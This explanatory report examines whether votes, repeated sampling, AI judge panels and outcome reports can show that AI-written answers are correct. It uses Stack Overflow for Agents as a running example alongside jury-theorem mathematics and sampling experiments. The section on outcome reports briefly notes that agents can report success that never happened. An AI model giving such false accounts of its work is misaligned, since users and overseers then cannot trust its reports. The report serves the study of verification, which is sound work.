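# Do votes and agreement among AI agents show that an AI-written answer is correct?

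## How votes, repeated attempts and reports are used to check AI answers

A large language model is a program that writes text, such as an essay, a mathematical proof or working computer code, in reply to a request. An AI agent is a model that can use tools to search, edit files and run programs, and can work for long stretches with little supervision. Models and agents now produce technical answers much faster than people can check them, so many users rely on agreement. They ask one model the same question twenty times and keep the most common answer, ask several models, or look at how many votes an answer has on a public site and how many people say it worked for them.

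Each of these practices relies on a count instead of checking the answer. The count is useful only if right answers attract more agreement than wrong ones, and the extent to which they do depends on who is voting and on what.

### Why checking is the scarce step

The imbalance is easiest to see in software, because programmers leave records of what they write and what they ship. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) reports their estimates that by the time developers were using autonomous agents, commits (saved changes to code) had risen by 180%, but the number of projects had risen by only 50% and releases by only 30%. Bhati attributes the gap to review, testing and integration, which slow every later step. The figures fit that explanation well, but limited demand for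 new releases could also account for some of the gap.

The number of human reviewers does not grow when agents write more code, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). Even a reviewer who means to be careful has reason to give the code only a quick glance if the consequences of a missed defect seem remote. In the survey behind *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 70.9% of reviewers said they ask the author for clarification when a person wrote the code, compared with 50.0% when an AI did. About half said they scrutinize AI-written code more strictly.

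Mathematicians have the same trouble because, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), AI systems can generate papers much faster than referees can read them. Checking is also a problem inside these systems, where an agent builds each new step on earlier results. If the checking is weak, false lemmas accumulate and ruin the run.

Checking an answer requires **ground truth**, which here means the correct answer as determined by something other than the vote being tested, such as an answer key, a proof checker or an expert audit. This is simple for a sum, but for software somebody first has to decide what "correct" means. Stack Overflow's *Dispatches from O'Reilly* (2026) describes how, if nobody writes that down in advance, a person ends up judging each result against a goal that exists only in their head. A written test moves part of that judgment into a program,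 which applies the same condition every time.

A **verifier** is any procedure that marks an answer right or wrong, such as the test just mentioned or a human referee. Verifiers can make two kinds of mistake, accepting an invalid answer or rejecting a valid one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* gives two rates for these mistakes, the chance that the verifier rejects an invalid answer and the chance that it rejects a valid one. The paper's design goal is to make the first rate as high as possible while keeping the second below a small fixed tolerance.

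A verifier that catches most errors can still pass many wrong answers when most of the answers it checks are wrong. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are valid. A verifier that rejects 90% of invalid answers and 5% of valid ones will pass 190 valid answers and 80 invalid ones, so about three in ten of the answers it passes are wrong. The verifier itself can also be faulty. Bhati cites an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks scored by automated tests. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that one leading model had not solved consistently and found material problems in the tests or task description in 59.4% of them. The share across the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model had struggled with.

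The **consensus answer** is the answer that voters give most often, whether or not it gets more than half the votes. The **agreement rate** is the share of voters who give that answer. If ten attempts at a problem produce "12" four times and six other numbers once each, the consensus answer is 12 and the agreement rate is 40%.

### A running case: Stack Overflow for Agents

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site where programmers vote on one another's answers, has been running since 2008. On 10 June 2026 the company opened a beta version of Stack Overflow for Agents, a service on which AI agents exchange what they have learned. It is a convenient example because it combines votes, reports of use and reputation. Stack Overflow says in its announcement that plausible answers have become easy to generate, but finding out which ones work in production is still hard. The company also wants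 to keep agents from repeating each other's work. An agent in San Francisco may spend twenty minutes working around a change in a software library when an agent in London solved the same problem five minutes earlier, and both lose what they learned when the session ends.

An agent that is planning a task, or is stuck on one, first searches the service's existing posts and uses one if it fits. If it finds nothing and then solves the problem itself, it drafts a new post. A skill file, which is a text file of instructions that the agent reads on joining, directs it to show the draft to its owner before publishing. InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* (2026) describes human approval as a requirement for publication. However, an owner may approve a draft without testing it, and one who couldn't have solved the problem without the agent may be unable to judge the solution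 well.

At launch there were three types of post. A *Question* sets out an unsolved problem, what the agent tried and where it got stuck. A *TIL* ("today I learned") records a debugging session, including what was broken, the root cause and the fix that worked. A *Blueprint* is a reusable design for a whole kind of system, and Stack Overflow holds it to the highest standard because one bad Blueprint can mislead every agent that builds such a system. Agents seem to prefer TILs and Blueprints to questions and answers, judging by the show notes of PHP Architect's December 2026 podcast episode, *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato*. The notes also list "playbooks" beside the original three types.

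After a post is published, other agents and developers can vote on it, which requires only reading it, or try its advice on a problem of their own and submit what Stack Overflow calls a verification. Velosa, in *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents*, lists three possible verdicts: the post worked as written, worked with changes, or did not work. Stack Overflow also asks for the changes and the conditions under which the fix worked. In this report's terms, a verification is an **outcome report**, a statement by a user or an agent about how an answer fared in use. The word "verification" suggests something stronger, but a verification on the platform is a verifier's output only if the agent actually ran a check that could have failed.

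In the last step, the platform combines the post's accumulated votes, replies and verifications into a trust summary. According to Velosa, verifications count for more than votes. The company tells agents to use trust to prioritise posts, not to treat it as a guarantee. This is sensible advice, because a ranking can save an agent time even if the top post is often wrong, provided the agent still tests any answer it uses.

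Reputation is a separate score that belongs to the agent's human owner. Every agent must have an owner with a Stack Overflow account, and owners earn reputation mainly when their agents verify other posts, and less when they write new ones. Alex Lato, the company's vice-president of product, says in Techstrong TV's *Verified Knowledge for AI Coding Agents* that the link to the owner is permanent and covers whatever the agent posts, votes for or verifies. This gives owners a reason to keep their agents honest. The reputation system also rewards owners for filing reports, and the announcement does not explain how the platform would recognise a false one.

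The link also doesn't make each vote a separate opinion. Lato mentions already having a dozen agents on the service. Twelve agents with one owner, and perhaps one underlying model, could easily make the same mistake. Statisticians account for this with an **effective number of votes**, which is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. For twelve nearly identical agents, it may be close to one.

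Stack Overflow's announcement gives no formula for trust, but related systems show what one can look like. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) presents Cairn, a research platform on which agents rate data sources, services and tools and attach evidence to their ratings. Cairn uses a Beta model, a standard way to estimate a success rate from a few reports, and gives old reports less weight. In the simplest textbook version, a post with *s* successes and *f* failures scores (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2). Two successes out of two score 0.75, while ninety out of a hundred score about 0.89, so a long record with some failures can score higher than a short perfect one. The formula handles small numbers of reports well, but it doesn't correct for a hundred reporters who all missed the same defect.

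The trust score in Stack Internal, Stack Overflow's separate product for private business knowledge, takes into account source, freshness, expertise, cross-checking and human confirmation, according to *Stack Overflow強化平台 助AI代理判讀企業知識可信度* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. In *cq*, its description of a similar open-source exchange, Mozilla.ai says that knowledge several agents have confirmed across several codebases should carry more weight than one model's best guess. All these methods rely on that intuition, which is right when the confirmations are independent.

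### Four signals

A single model can give different answers across **repeated attempts** at the same question because it picks its words partly at random. **Self-consistency** is the practice of sampling many such attempts and returning the most common answer. Each attempt's "vote" is the answer it reaches, and no person or model judges the answers. Each attempt starts from the question alone, so the attempts can't copy one another, but they all draw on what the model learned in training, including its misconceptions. The method also needs answers that can be matched, which is easy with numbers but harder with programs, because two programs can look different and do the same thing.

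A **panel** consists of several different models. Its members may each answer the question, as in self-consistency but with more varied voters. Or they may act as judges, who read another model's answer and say whether it is right, or which of two answers is better. Judges therefore see a finished, often persuasive text before they vote, and in some designs they also see the other judges' opinions. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Bhati, 2026) examines what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it. Bhati planted errors in material written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and had Claude and models from other companies review it. Even pooled, the reviews caught only 56.7% of the planted errors, as scored by an automated matcher, so material may well contain errors when such reviewers report none.

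**Public votes** differ from both in that nobody chooses the voters, who may be humans or agents. They usually see the answer's wording and often its current score. The criterion for voting is also loose. An upvote may mean that the answer is correct, but it may equally mean that it was clear, early or welcome. Velosa records an example from Stack Overflow's own discussion forum, where the post announcing the new service for agents stood at minus 48 because voters disliked the plan, not because they thought the announcement was factually false.

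**Outcome reports** come from voters who have used the answer. They have seen the post, any trust information that comes with it, and what happened on their own machine, and they are reporting on that one occasion. This is closer to ground truth than a vote based on reading, but an answer can run without being correct. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of people building software with AI, describes failures that survived a working demonstration, including a fix that silently disabled the checking of user input, out-of-date packages, and a mismatch between the two halves of an application. Participants caught these only by reading the code. An agent that applied the input fix, saw the error message vanish and reported "worked as written" would have accurately described what it saw. Agents can also report success that never happened, as Velosa warns. A company that can see whether its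 own test suites pass has stronger evidence than any such report.

### How to measure whether agreement works

A small invented example is enough to define the measures. Five voters each answer ten questions, and an answer key supplies the ground truth.

| Question | Votes for the correct answer | Votes for wrong answers | Agreement rate | Consensus answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | none | 100% | right |
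| 2 | 5 | none | 100% | right |
| 3 | 5 | none | 100% | right |
| 4 | 0 | 5 for the same answer | 100% | wrong |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% | right |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 80% | right |
| 7 | 1 | 4 for the same answer | 80% | wrong |
| 8 | 3 | 2 for different answers | 60% | right |
| 9 | 2 | 3 for different answers | 40% | right |
| 10 | 1 | 3 for one answer, 1 for another | 60% | wrong |

The *accuracy of the consensus answer* is 7 out of 10, or 70%. Of the 50 votes, 30 were correct, so a voter picked at random is right 60% of the time, and voting improves on that by ten percentage points. The consensus can be correct even without a majority. On question 9, only two voters found the right answer, but the other three each gave a different wrong answer.

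*Accuracy among unanimous answers* is 3 out of 4, because all five voters made the same mistake on question 4. If voters who are each wrong 40% of the time erred independently, all five would be wrong together on about one question in a hundred. Researchers call mistakes **correlated errors** when they fall on the same questions more often than independence would predict. Here the voters also converged on one **shared wrong answer**, which is worse because the votes look the same as they would for a correct answer.

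**Calibration** is how closely stated or implied confidence matches the actual rate of being right. If the agreement rate were well calibrated, answers with 80% agreement would be right about 80% of the time. In the table, two of the three answers with 80% agreement are right. Over all ten questions, the average agreement rate is 80% but the consensus answer is right only 70% of the time, so anyone who treats the agreement rate as the probability that an answer is right will be overconfident.

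**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right consensus answer has a higher agreement rate than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. If the right answer has the higher agreement rate in eight pairs and ties in six, the AUROC is (8 + 3) / 21, or about 0.52, so the agreement rate is barely better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones.

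**Coverage** is the share of questions on which at least one attempt is correct. Here it is 9 out of 10, because question 4 is the only one nobody answered correctly. **Selection** means choosing one answer to return without knowing which is correct. Voting selects the correct answer on seven of those nine questions. On the other two, questions 7 and 10, only one voter had the right answer and the others outvoted it. More attempts can raise coverage, but a user benefits only if the selection method picks a correct one.

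The example separates two easily confused questions. One is whether the consensus answer beats a single voter, which it does here by 70% to 60%. Theory addresses when a majority can be expected to do so. The comparison should be explicit about which single voter it uses, because a panel can beat its average member and still lose to its best one.

The other question is whether the agreement rate can be used to tell which answers are wrong. This matters most for **abstention**, which means declining to answer, or passing the question to a person, when the signal of correctness is too weak. Suppose a system returns only answers with at least 80% agreement. It then answers seven of the ten questions and gets five right, or 71%, barely better than the 70% it would get by answering all ten. If the agreement rates stay the same but the three errors fall on the three questions with the least agreement,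 the consensus answer is still right 70% of the time, but AUROC rises to 1 and all seven answers the system returns are correct.

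## Theory: when a majority is likely to be right

The mathematical case for trusting a majority goes back to the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, which is above one half (competence), and that one voter being right doesn't make another more or less likely to be right (independence). If both assumptions hold, the majority of an odd number of voters becomes more reliable as the number grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

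Suppose nine voters are each independently right 70% of the time. The majority is right if at least five of them are. The chance that exactly *k* of the nine are right is the number of ways to choose *k* voters from nine, times 0.7 to the power *k*, times 0.3 to the power 9 − *k*. For five, six, seven, eight and nine right votes, this gives 17.2%, 26.7%, 26.7%, 15.6% and 4.0%, which add up (before rounding) to 90.1%. Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 30% for a single voter to about 10% for the majority.

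Whether majority voting improves accuracy, and by how much, depends on how often each voter is right. If the nine voters are each right 55% of the time, their majority is right only 62% of the time. If they are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right 27% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that figure further.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, a majority's chance of being right can approach certainty as the group grows even if some voters are better than others, as long as they are competent on average. But adding voters can then also make the majority less accurate. For example, a voter who is right 90% of the time does better alone than on a panel with two voters who are each right 60% of the time, because the panel's majority is right only 79% of the time.

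### Voters who make the same mistakes

Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy. Even voters who never communicate can rely on the same misleading evidence or use the same bad method they were taught. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such influences common causes, and they usually make voters more likely to be right or wrong together.

Suppose four in five questions are ordinary, and each voter is right on them 85% of the time. The rest are misleading, and each voter is right on them only 10% of the time. Each voter is then right 70% of the time overall. Suppose also that the voters err independently on any one question. A majority of nine would be right 79.6% of the time, compared with 90.1% if each voter had a 70% chance of being right on every question. The majority gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so even a majority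 of a million voters would be right only 80% of the time.

Applying the theorem separately to each kind of question makes the votes independent, but the competence assumption then fails for the misleading questions, which voters get right less than half the time. The encyclopedia describes this as a fundamental tension between the two assumptions, because holding more of the shared circumstances fixed makes independence more plausible but makes it less plausible that voters are competent in every case. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann have proved a version of the theorem that allows for misleading circumstances. Under its assumptions, larger groups are still more reliable, but their reliability levels off at the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither answer.

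The usual measure of dependence is the correlation ρ (rho) between one voter being right and another being right. In the example, a randomly chosen voter is wrong 30% of the time, but 60% of the time when another voter got the same question wrong. That increase is 43% of the way from 30% to 100%, so ρ is 0.43. If the voters were independent, the figure would stay at 30% and ρ would be 0. If they were always right or wrong together, ρ would be 1.

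The effective number of votes follows from ρ in a few steps. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *p* be the chance that a vote is right. The variance of a single score, which measures how much it fluctuates, is *p*(1 − *p*). The variance of the total of *n* scores is the sum of their separate variances plus a covariance for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of voters. Each covariance is ρ*p*(1 − *p*), so

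variance of the total = *np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the share of votes that are right. For *m* independent votes, that variance would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives

effective number of votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

As *n* grows, the equivalent number of independent votes approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. The nine voters in the example are equivalent to about two independent ones, and adding more such voters can never raise that above 2.3. Even a small correlation matters when there are many votes. At ρ = 0.1, a thousand votes are equivalent to just under ten independent ones. The formula comes from survey statistics, where several people from one household give a pollster less information than the same number of strangers would. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply it to repeated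 attempts by a language model, treating the attempts at one problem like the members of one household.

This number measures how precisely a set of votes estimates the voters' accuracy, not how often their majority is right. Two independent voters who toss a coin when they disagree are right 70% of the time, no better than one voter alone. The nine correlated voters count as about two in the formula, but their majority is right almost 80% of the time. Bay and Yearick separate these two uses of the number for the same reason.

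The distinction matters most for repeated attempts by one model. Fresh attempts at the same question under the same settings are independent, like tosses of one coin. They look correlated only when we pool questions of varying difficulty. When ρ is large, testing a model on more questions therefore measures its accuracy better than sampling the same ones again, but we can't tell from ρ whether the model's most common answer to a particular question is correct.

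### More than two possible answers

Most technical questions have more than two possible answers. *Epistemic democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extends Condorcet's theorem to such questions. Each voter can be right less than half the time, as long as they are more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one.

When one model attempts a question repeatedly, we can treat each possible answer as having a fixed probability. The model might give the correct answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and other wrong answers the rest of the time. By the law of large numbers, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability as attempts accumulate, so the most probable answer eventually wins, whether or not it is correct.

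The table compares this question with another that the model also gets right 30% of the time, but on which no two wrong attempts agree. Ties are broken at random.

| Attempts | At least one attempt is correct | Vote is right when 40% of attempts give one wrong answer | Vote is right when all wrong answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 36% | 54% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 27% | 99.8% |
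| 100 | over 99.9% | 11% | over 99.9% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | under 1% | over 99.9% |

The model is equally accurate on both questions, and coverage rises equally fast. When the wrong answers are all different, the correct answer needs only a few votes to win, so 25 attempts are almost always enough. When one wrong answer is popular, voting helps a little at first because it filters out the scattered errors. After that, more attempts make the popular wrong answer more likely to win.

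As the number of attempts grows, the accuracy of voting across a set of questions approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this share the modal ceiling (the mode is the most common value), and they measured it at 45% in one log of a small model's answers to competition mathematics problems. More attempts can't raise the ceiling, but a different prompt or anything else that changes the model's answer probabilities might, and so might mixing in another model. A verifier could do better than the vote by picking a correct answer from the minority, but only if it can recognise one.

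Bay and Yearick suggest stopping after a number of attempts on the order of the "effective number of answers", which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared answer probabilities. That seems too few when the two leading answers are almost equally likely. On the question with the popular wrong answer, the effective number is about four, but after 25 attempts the vote still picks the correct answer 27% of the time, and this rate eventually falls to zero with more attempts. The gap between the two leading answers matters more here than the number of answers. Stopping early would also have been better in this case, but a user who doesn't know the correct answer couldn't tell.

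### A formula for shared wrong answers

Different models have different answer probabilities, so a panel may escape an error that one model repeats. It won't escape an error that all its members share. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, derived a formula for how often a whole panel agrees on the same wrong answer. It has four inputs:

- *a*, the average accuracy of the models
- ρ, the correlation between their errors
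- *s*, the chance that a model that is wrong gives the shared wrong answer instead of one of its own
- *M*, the number of models

In Liu's model, each question has its own difficulty, which sets the chance that any panel member gets it right. These chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with average *a* and a spread chosen to produce the correlation ρ. A model that errs gives the shared wrong answer with probability *s*, and otherwise gives a wrong answer that nobody else gives. With *k* = 1/ρ − 1, the formula is

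chance of unanimous error = *s*ᴹ × the product of [(1 − *a*)*k* + *j*] / (*k* + *j*) for *j* = 0, 1, …, *M* − 1.

The product is the chance that all *M* models are wrong, and *s*ᴹ is the chance that, when they are, they all give the shared answer. Suppose three models are each right 70% of the time, with ρ = 0.4 and *s* = 0.8, so *k* = 1.5. The first model is wrong 30% of the time (0.45/1.5). When it is wrong, the second is also wrong 58% of the time (1.45/2.5), and when both are wrong, so is the third 70% of the time (2.45/3.5). All three are wrong on 12.2% of questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 12.2% × 0.8³ = 6.2% of questions. If the models erred independently, the latter figure would be 0.3³ × 0.8³ = 1.4%.

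Correlation also makes the models right together more often. By the same method, all three are right on 50.0% of questions, compared with 34.3% if they were independent.

| | Independent errors | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 34.3% | 50.0% |
| All three give the same wrong answer | 1.4% | 6.2% |
| All three agree | 35.7% | 56.3% |
| Unanimous answer is right | 96.1% | 88.9% |

So a user of the correlated panel sees unanimous answers much more often but has less reason to trust them. About one unanimous answer in nine is wrong, compared with one in 26 if the agents were independent.

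The result depends on the assumption that there is only one shared wrong answer. If the 80% were split between two popular wrong answers, 50% on one and 30% on the other, we would replace 0.8³ with 0.5³ + 0.3³, and unanimous error would fall to 1.9%. Liu uses this version for multiple-choice tests, where only a few wrong answers are possible. On a test with ten options, the single-answer formula predicted unanimous errors on 41% of questions, but the actual figure was 14%.

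The formula could also be too optimistic about large panels because it applies the same *s* to every question, which gives each added model an independent 20% chance of avoiding the shared error. Real misconceptions probably vary in strength. Suppose *s* is 1 on half of the questions that everyone gets wrong and 0.6 on the other half, which still averages 0.8. The chance that ten models all give the same wrong answer is then about 50%, compared with 11% if *s* is 0.8 throughout, because adding models does little about an error that nearly every model has learned.

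Liu also gives a formula for the accuracy of the consensus answer, which assumes that ties are resolved in favour of the correct answer. In the three-model example, the formula gives 77.8%, but breaking ties at random lowers this to 74.0%. The gain over a single model is then four percentage points, about half the gain calculated with the formula.

The formulas also need inputs that can't be calculated from votes alone. Measuring accuracy, error correlation and *s* requires knowing which answers were wrong, so someone has to first test the panel on questions with known answers. Liu estimates that a few hundred questions are enough. The predictions then apply to new questions only to the extent that those questions resemble the test questions.

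### Rules meant to beat a plain count

Two well-known rules are meant to improve on a plain count of votes. One, proposed by the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene in 1979, estimates each voter's reliability without an answer key, but it needs many questions with several votes on each. The procedure starts by treating the majority answers as provisionally correct. It then compares each voter's answers with these to estimate how often the voter makes each kind of mistake, reweights the voters based on those estimates, and recalculates the provisional answers. It repeats the comparison, reweighting and recalculation until the results stop changing.

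The weights can differ a great deal. For a two-answer question with independent voters, the best weight for a voter who is right with probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). This is 2.20 for a voter who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time, so one of the better voters outweighs five of the weaker ones, even though the five would win a plain count.

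Dawid and Skene's method assumes that voters err independently once the correct answer is fixed, and that each voter's error rates stay the same from question to question. It also needs voters who are right often enough at the start to make the provisional answers mostly correct. The method works badly when voters share errors. If a panel of five includes three copies of the same model that always give the same answer, the copies form a majority on every question and match every provisional answer. The method then estimates their error rate as zero and gives them more weight than they had in the plain count.

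The other rule can work on a single question, but each voter must also predict how everyone else will answer. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) choose the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people say yes because Philadelphia is a large and famous city in the state. They expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know about Harrisburg say no, but many of them expect to be outvoted because they realise the mistake is common. Both groups therefore predict a large yes vote. The actual yes vote is smaller than predicted, which makes the correct answer, "no", surprisingly popular.

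Asking voters how confident they are would not achieve the same result. Prelec and colleagues proved this with idealised models of two questions, the Philadelphia question and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). The voters in these models reason perfectly from what they know.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
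| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share voting yes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | no | yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidences and differ only in the predictions. Any rule that uses only votes and confidences must therefore give the same answer to both questions and get one of them wrong.

The proof that the surprisingly popular answer is correct assumes a very large group of voters who know how the votes would split if yes were correct and if no were correct, but don't know which is correct. Their predictions of the vote therefore fall between the two splits. An answer gets more votes when it is correct than when it is incorrect, so the correct answer must get a larger share of the votes than voters predicted on average. The proof also assumes that the voters' private evidence is independent once the correct answer is fixed. With more than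 two possible answers, several can get more votes than predicted, so Prelec and colleagues use a more complicated rule and assume that people who vote for an answer think it more probable than other voters do.

The rule can still help when real voters fall somewhat short of this. If some people find the prediction too hard and guess an even split, the result moves towards the plain majority, but the rule still pushes it in the right direction. In the team's own tests, on 490 questions that people answered, the rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. Those tests don't show whether language models can predict one another's answers well enough. The rule also needs an informed minority to find, and there is none if nobody in the group has heard of Harrisburg.

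### Divided panels and unanimous ones

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, show that split panels are normal even when both of Condorcet's assumptions hold, although a user may take a split as a sign that something has gone wrong. They count a panel as visibly divided if at least two advisers are on each side of a two-answer question. A panel of twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time has two dissenters on average. It is visibly divided about 61% of the time, but its majority is right more than 99.999% of the time.

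As a panel grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become nearly certain, but at different speeds. Sasahara and colleagues found that a correct majority is always more likely than a split when the advisers' accuracy is at least 80%. At lower accuracy, a split becomes at least as likely once the panel is large enough, starting with 14 advisers at 70% accuracy and six at 60%. A divided panel can still have a correct majority, so the two events overlap. These thresholds are hard to apply because they depend on the advisers' accuracy on the question at hand, and an average over easy and hard questions can be misleading.

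The size of a majority's lead is more informative than the fact that there is a majority. If voters are independent and each is right with probability *p*, the odds that the majority is right are *p*/(1 − *p*) raised to the power of its lead in votes. With fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, counting a tie as half. If they divide 8 to 6, the lead is two votes and the chance that the majority is right drops to 84.5%, the same as if only two advisers had voted and both had agreed.

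Too little disagreement can also be a warning. If a panel splits less often than independent voters of the same accuracy would, its members may be sharing errors. Sasahara and colleagues call this shortfall a "dissent deficit" and point out that easy questions and unequal accuracies can also cause one, so an investigator has to allow for those first. A dissent deficit is measured over many questions, so it doesn't identify which of the unanimous answers are wrong. All of this applies to voters who answer separately. Voters who see one another's answers and revise their own can come to agree without any new evidence.

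If nine independent voters who are each right 70% of the time all agree on a two-answer question, they are right 99.95% of the time. The nine voters described earlier are also each right 70% of the time, but one in five of their questions is misleading. When all nine of them agree, they are right only 71% of the time, which is barely more often than one voter alone.

A user can't tell from the votes alone which of these situations they are in. Goodin, in the journal *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, notes that if a large electorate divides 60 to 40, the theorem's logic implies that the average voter's chance of being right is either 60% or 40%. The count fits both possibilities equally well. If the vote is unanimous, the chance is either 100% or 0%. Condorcet chose between the two possibilities by assuming that voters are right more often than not, which may be a fair assumption about questions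 in general but false for the particular question being asked.

This is a practical problem for any system that accepts an answer when its judges agree and requests help only when they don't. If every judge makes the same mistake, the system accepts the wrong answer without requesting help. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses this failure in panels of AI judges that decide whether claims are factual without consulting a reference. It estimates when a panel's agreement is too risky to accept and has those claims checked against a trusted source.

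## Experiments that ask one model the same question many times

Most experiments with repeated attempts use maths problems, whose short numerical answers are easy to compare and mark. Voting on repeated attempts goes back to *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). Researchers already knew that models solve more problems when they write out their reasoning first, but models usually chose the most likely next word at every step, which produces a single line of reasoning. Sampling several lines of reasoning and choosing the most common final answer improved the results of all four models on every task in the study, without extra training or human labels.

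Two years later, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 attempts per problem for *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). Coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved, kept rising as they added attempts, but the methods for selecting an answer did not keep up. Bay and Yearick quote the paper's finding that majority voting and reward models (models that score answers) "plateau beyond several hundred samples".

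### Where voting levels off

Bay and Yearick measured the gap in Brown's published logs and in a second set, in which a very small model attempted each of 500 competition problems 256 times.

| Problems | Model | One attempt right | Consensus answer right | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 93% | 97% | 100% |
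| MATH-500 (competition maths) | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 27% | 45% | 88% |

Voting clearly helped in all three cases. It removed more than half of the largest model's errors, but only a quarter of the smallest model's errors on the harder problems. In that last case, the accuracy of the consensus answer had nearly stopped improving by about 64 attempts. On 43% of the problems, at least one of the 256 attempts was correct but the vote still produced a wrong answer.

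Coverage somewhat overstates what a model can do, because a model that makes thousands of attempts will sometimes get the right number by luck. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) notes that coverage on multiple-choice questions approaches 100% with enough attempts. Some of the gap between coverage and voting therefore comes from lucky guesses, which no selection method should be expected to identify.

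The small model was right in more than half of its attempts on only 20% of the MATH-500 problems, but its consensus answer was right on 45%. On the other 25%, the correct answer won without a majority because the wrong attempts were spread over many answers. A user who accepted only majority answers would have rejected more than half of the correct consensus answers.

Starting a fresh session wouldn't have helped either. The model's success rate on a given problem hardly changed across five separate sessions.

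The gain from voting also varies widely between models. In *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, Shu (2026) tested two models on 190 of the harder MATH-500 problems. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini was right in 64.1% of single attempts, and a majority vote over 17 attempts did no better, at 63.9%. Shu counted each vote only as right or wrong, so the correct answer needed more than half the votes. Counting the votes for each answer separately might have done somewhat better, for the reason just given.

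The errors of gpt-4o-mini had a correlation of 0.66 across attempts, which caps the effective number of votes at about 1.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model that was right in 84.1% of single attempts, had a correlation of only 0.13, for a cap of nearly eight. The amount of shared error therefore differs between models, but the higher cap doesn't prove that voting would help DeepSeek-V4-Flash more.

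Shu's data can also be used to check the rule that a majority's reliability depends on its lead. If the attempts were independent across the whole set of problems, a one-vote majority would be right as often as a single attempt. Seven attempts by gpt-4o-mini split four to three between right and wrong 59 times, and the majority was right in 26 of those cases, or 44%, well below the 64% for a single attempt. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the majority was right in 38 of 51 such cases, or 75%, compared with 84% for a single attempt. Close votes tend to occur on harder problems, so a narrow majority deserves less trust than the model's average accuracy would suggest.

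### When all the attempts agree and are wrong

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested whether unanimous votes can be trusted on multiple-choice medical questions. It used an existing system that asks one model for eight answers, each with a written justification. If all eight agree, the system stops. If they differ, it searches a medical library for evidence on the disputed points and asks again, for up to eight rounds.

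The system stops as soon as the attempts agree, so the final agreement rate is 100% for every question on which they converge. Later rounds also include an instruction to answer "towards lower entropy", meaning with less spread. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the final agreement rate predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.512, which is close to guessing. Agreement in the first round was more informative, with an AUROC of 0.677.

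The main model was Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The table gives its results for questions on which all eight attempts agreed at once.

| Question set | Unanimous in the first round | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |

On MedQA, 100 of 746 unanimous answers were wrong. On the expert-level set, where the model's overall accuracy was close to chance, nearly four in five unanimous answers were wrong. An answer that gets all eight votes can therefore have an 87% or a 21% chance of being right, depending on how hard the questions are for the model.

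Wang and colleagues looked for evidence beyond the votes in two ways. The first was to check whether the eight justifications support one another. A program extracts the concluding claim from each justification by searching near the end for words such as "therefore" and "most likely". For every pair of claims, a second language model estimates how strongly each implies the other. The pair's score is the lower of the two estimates, and the question's score is the average over all 28 pairs.

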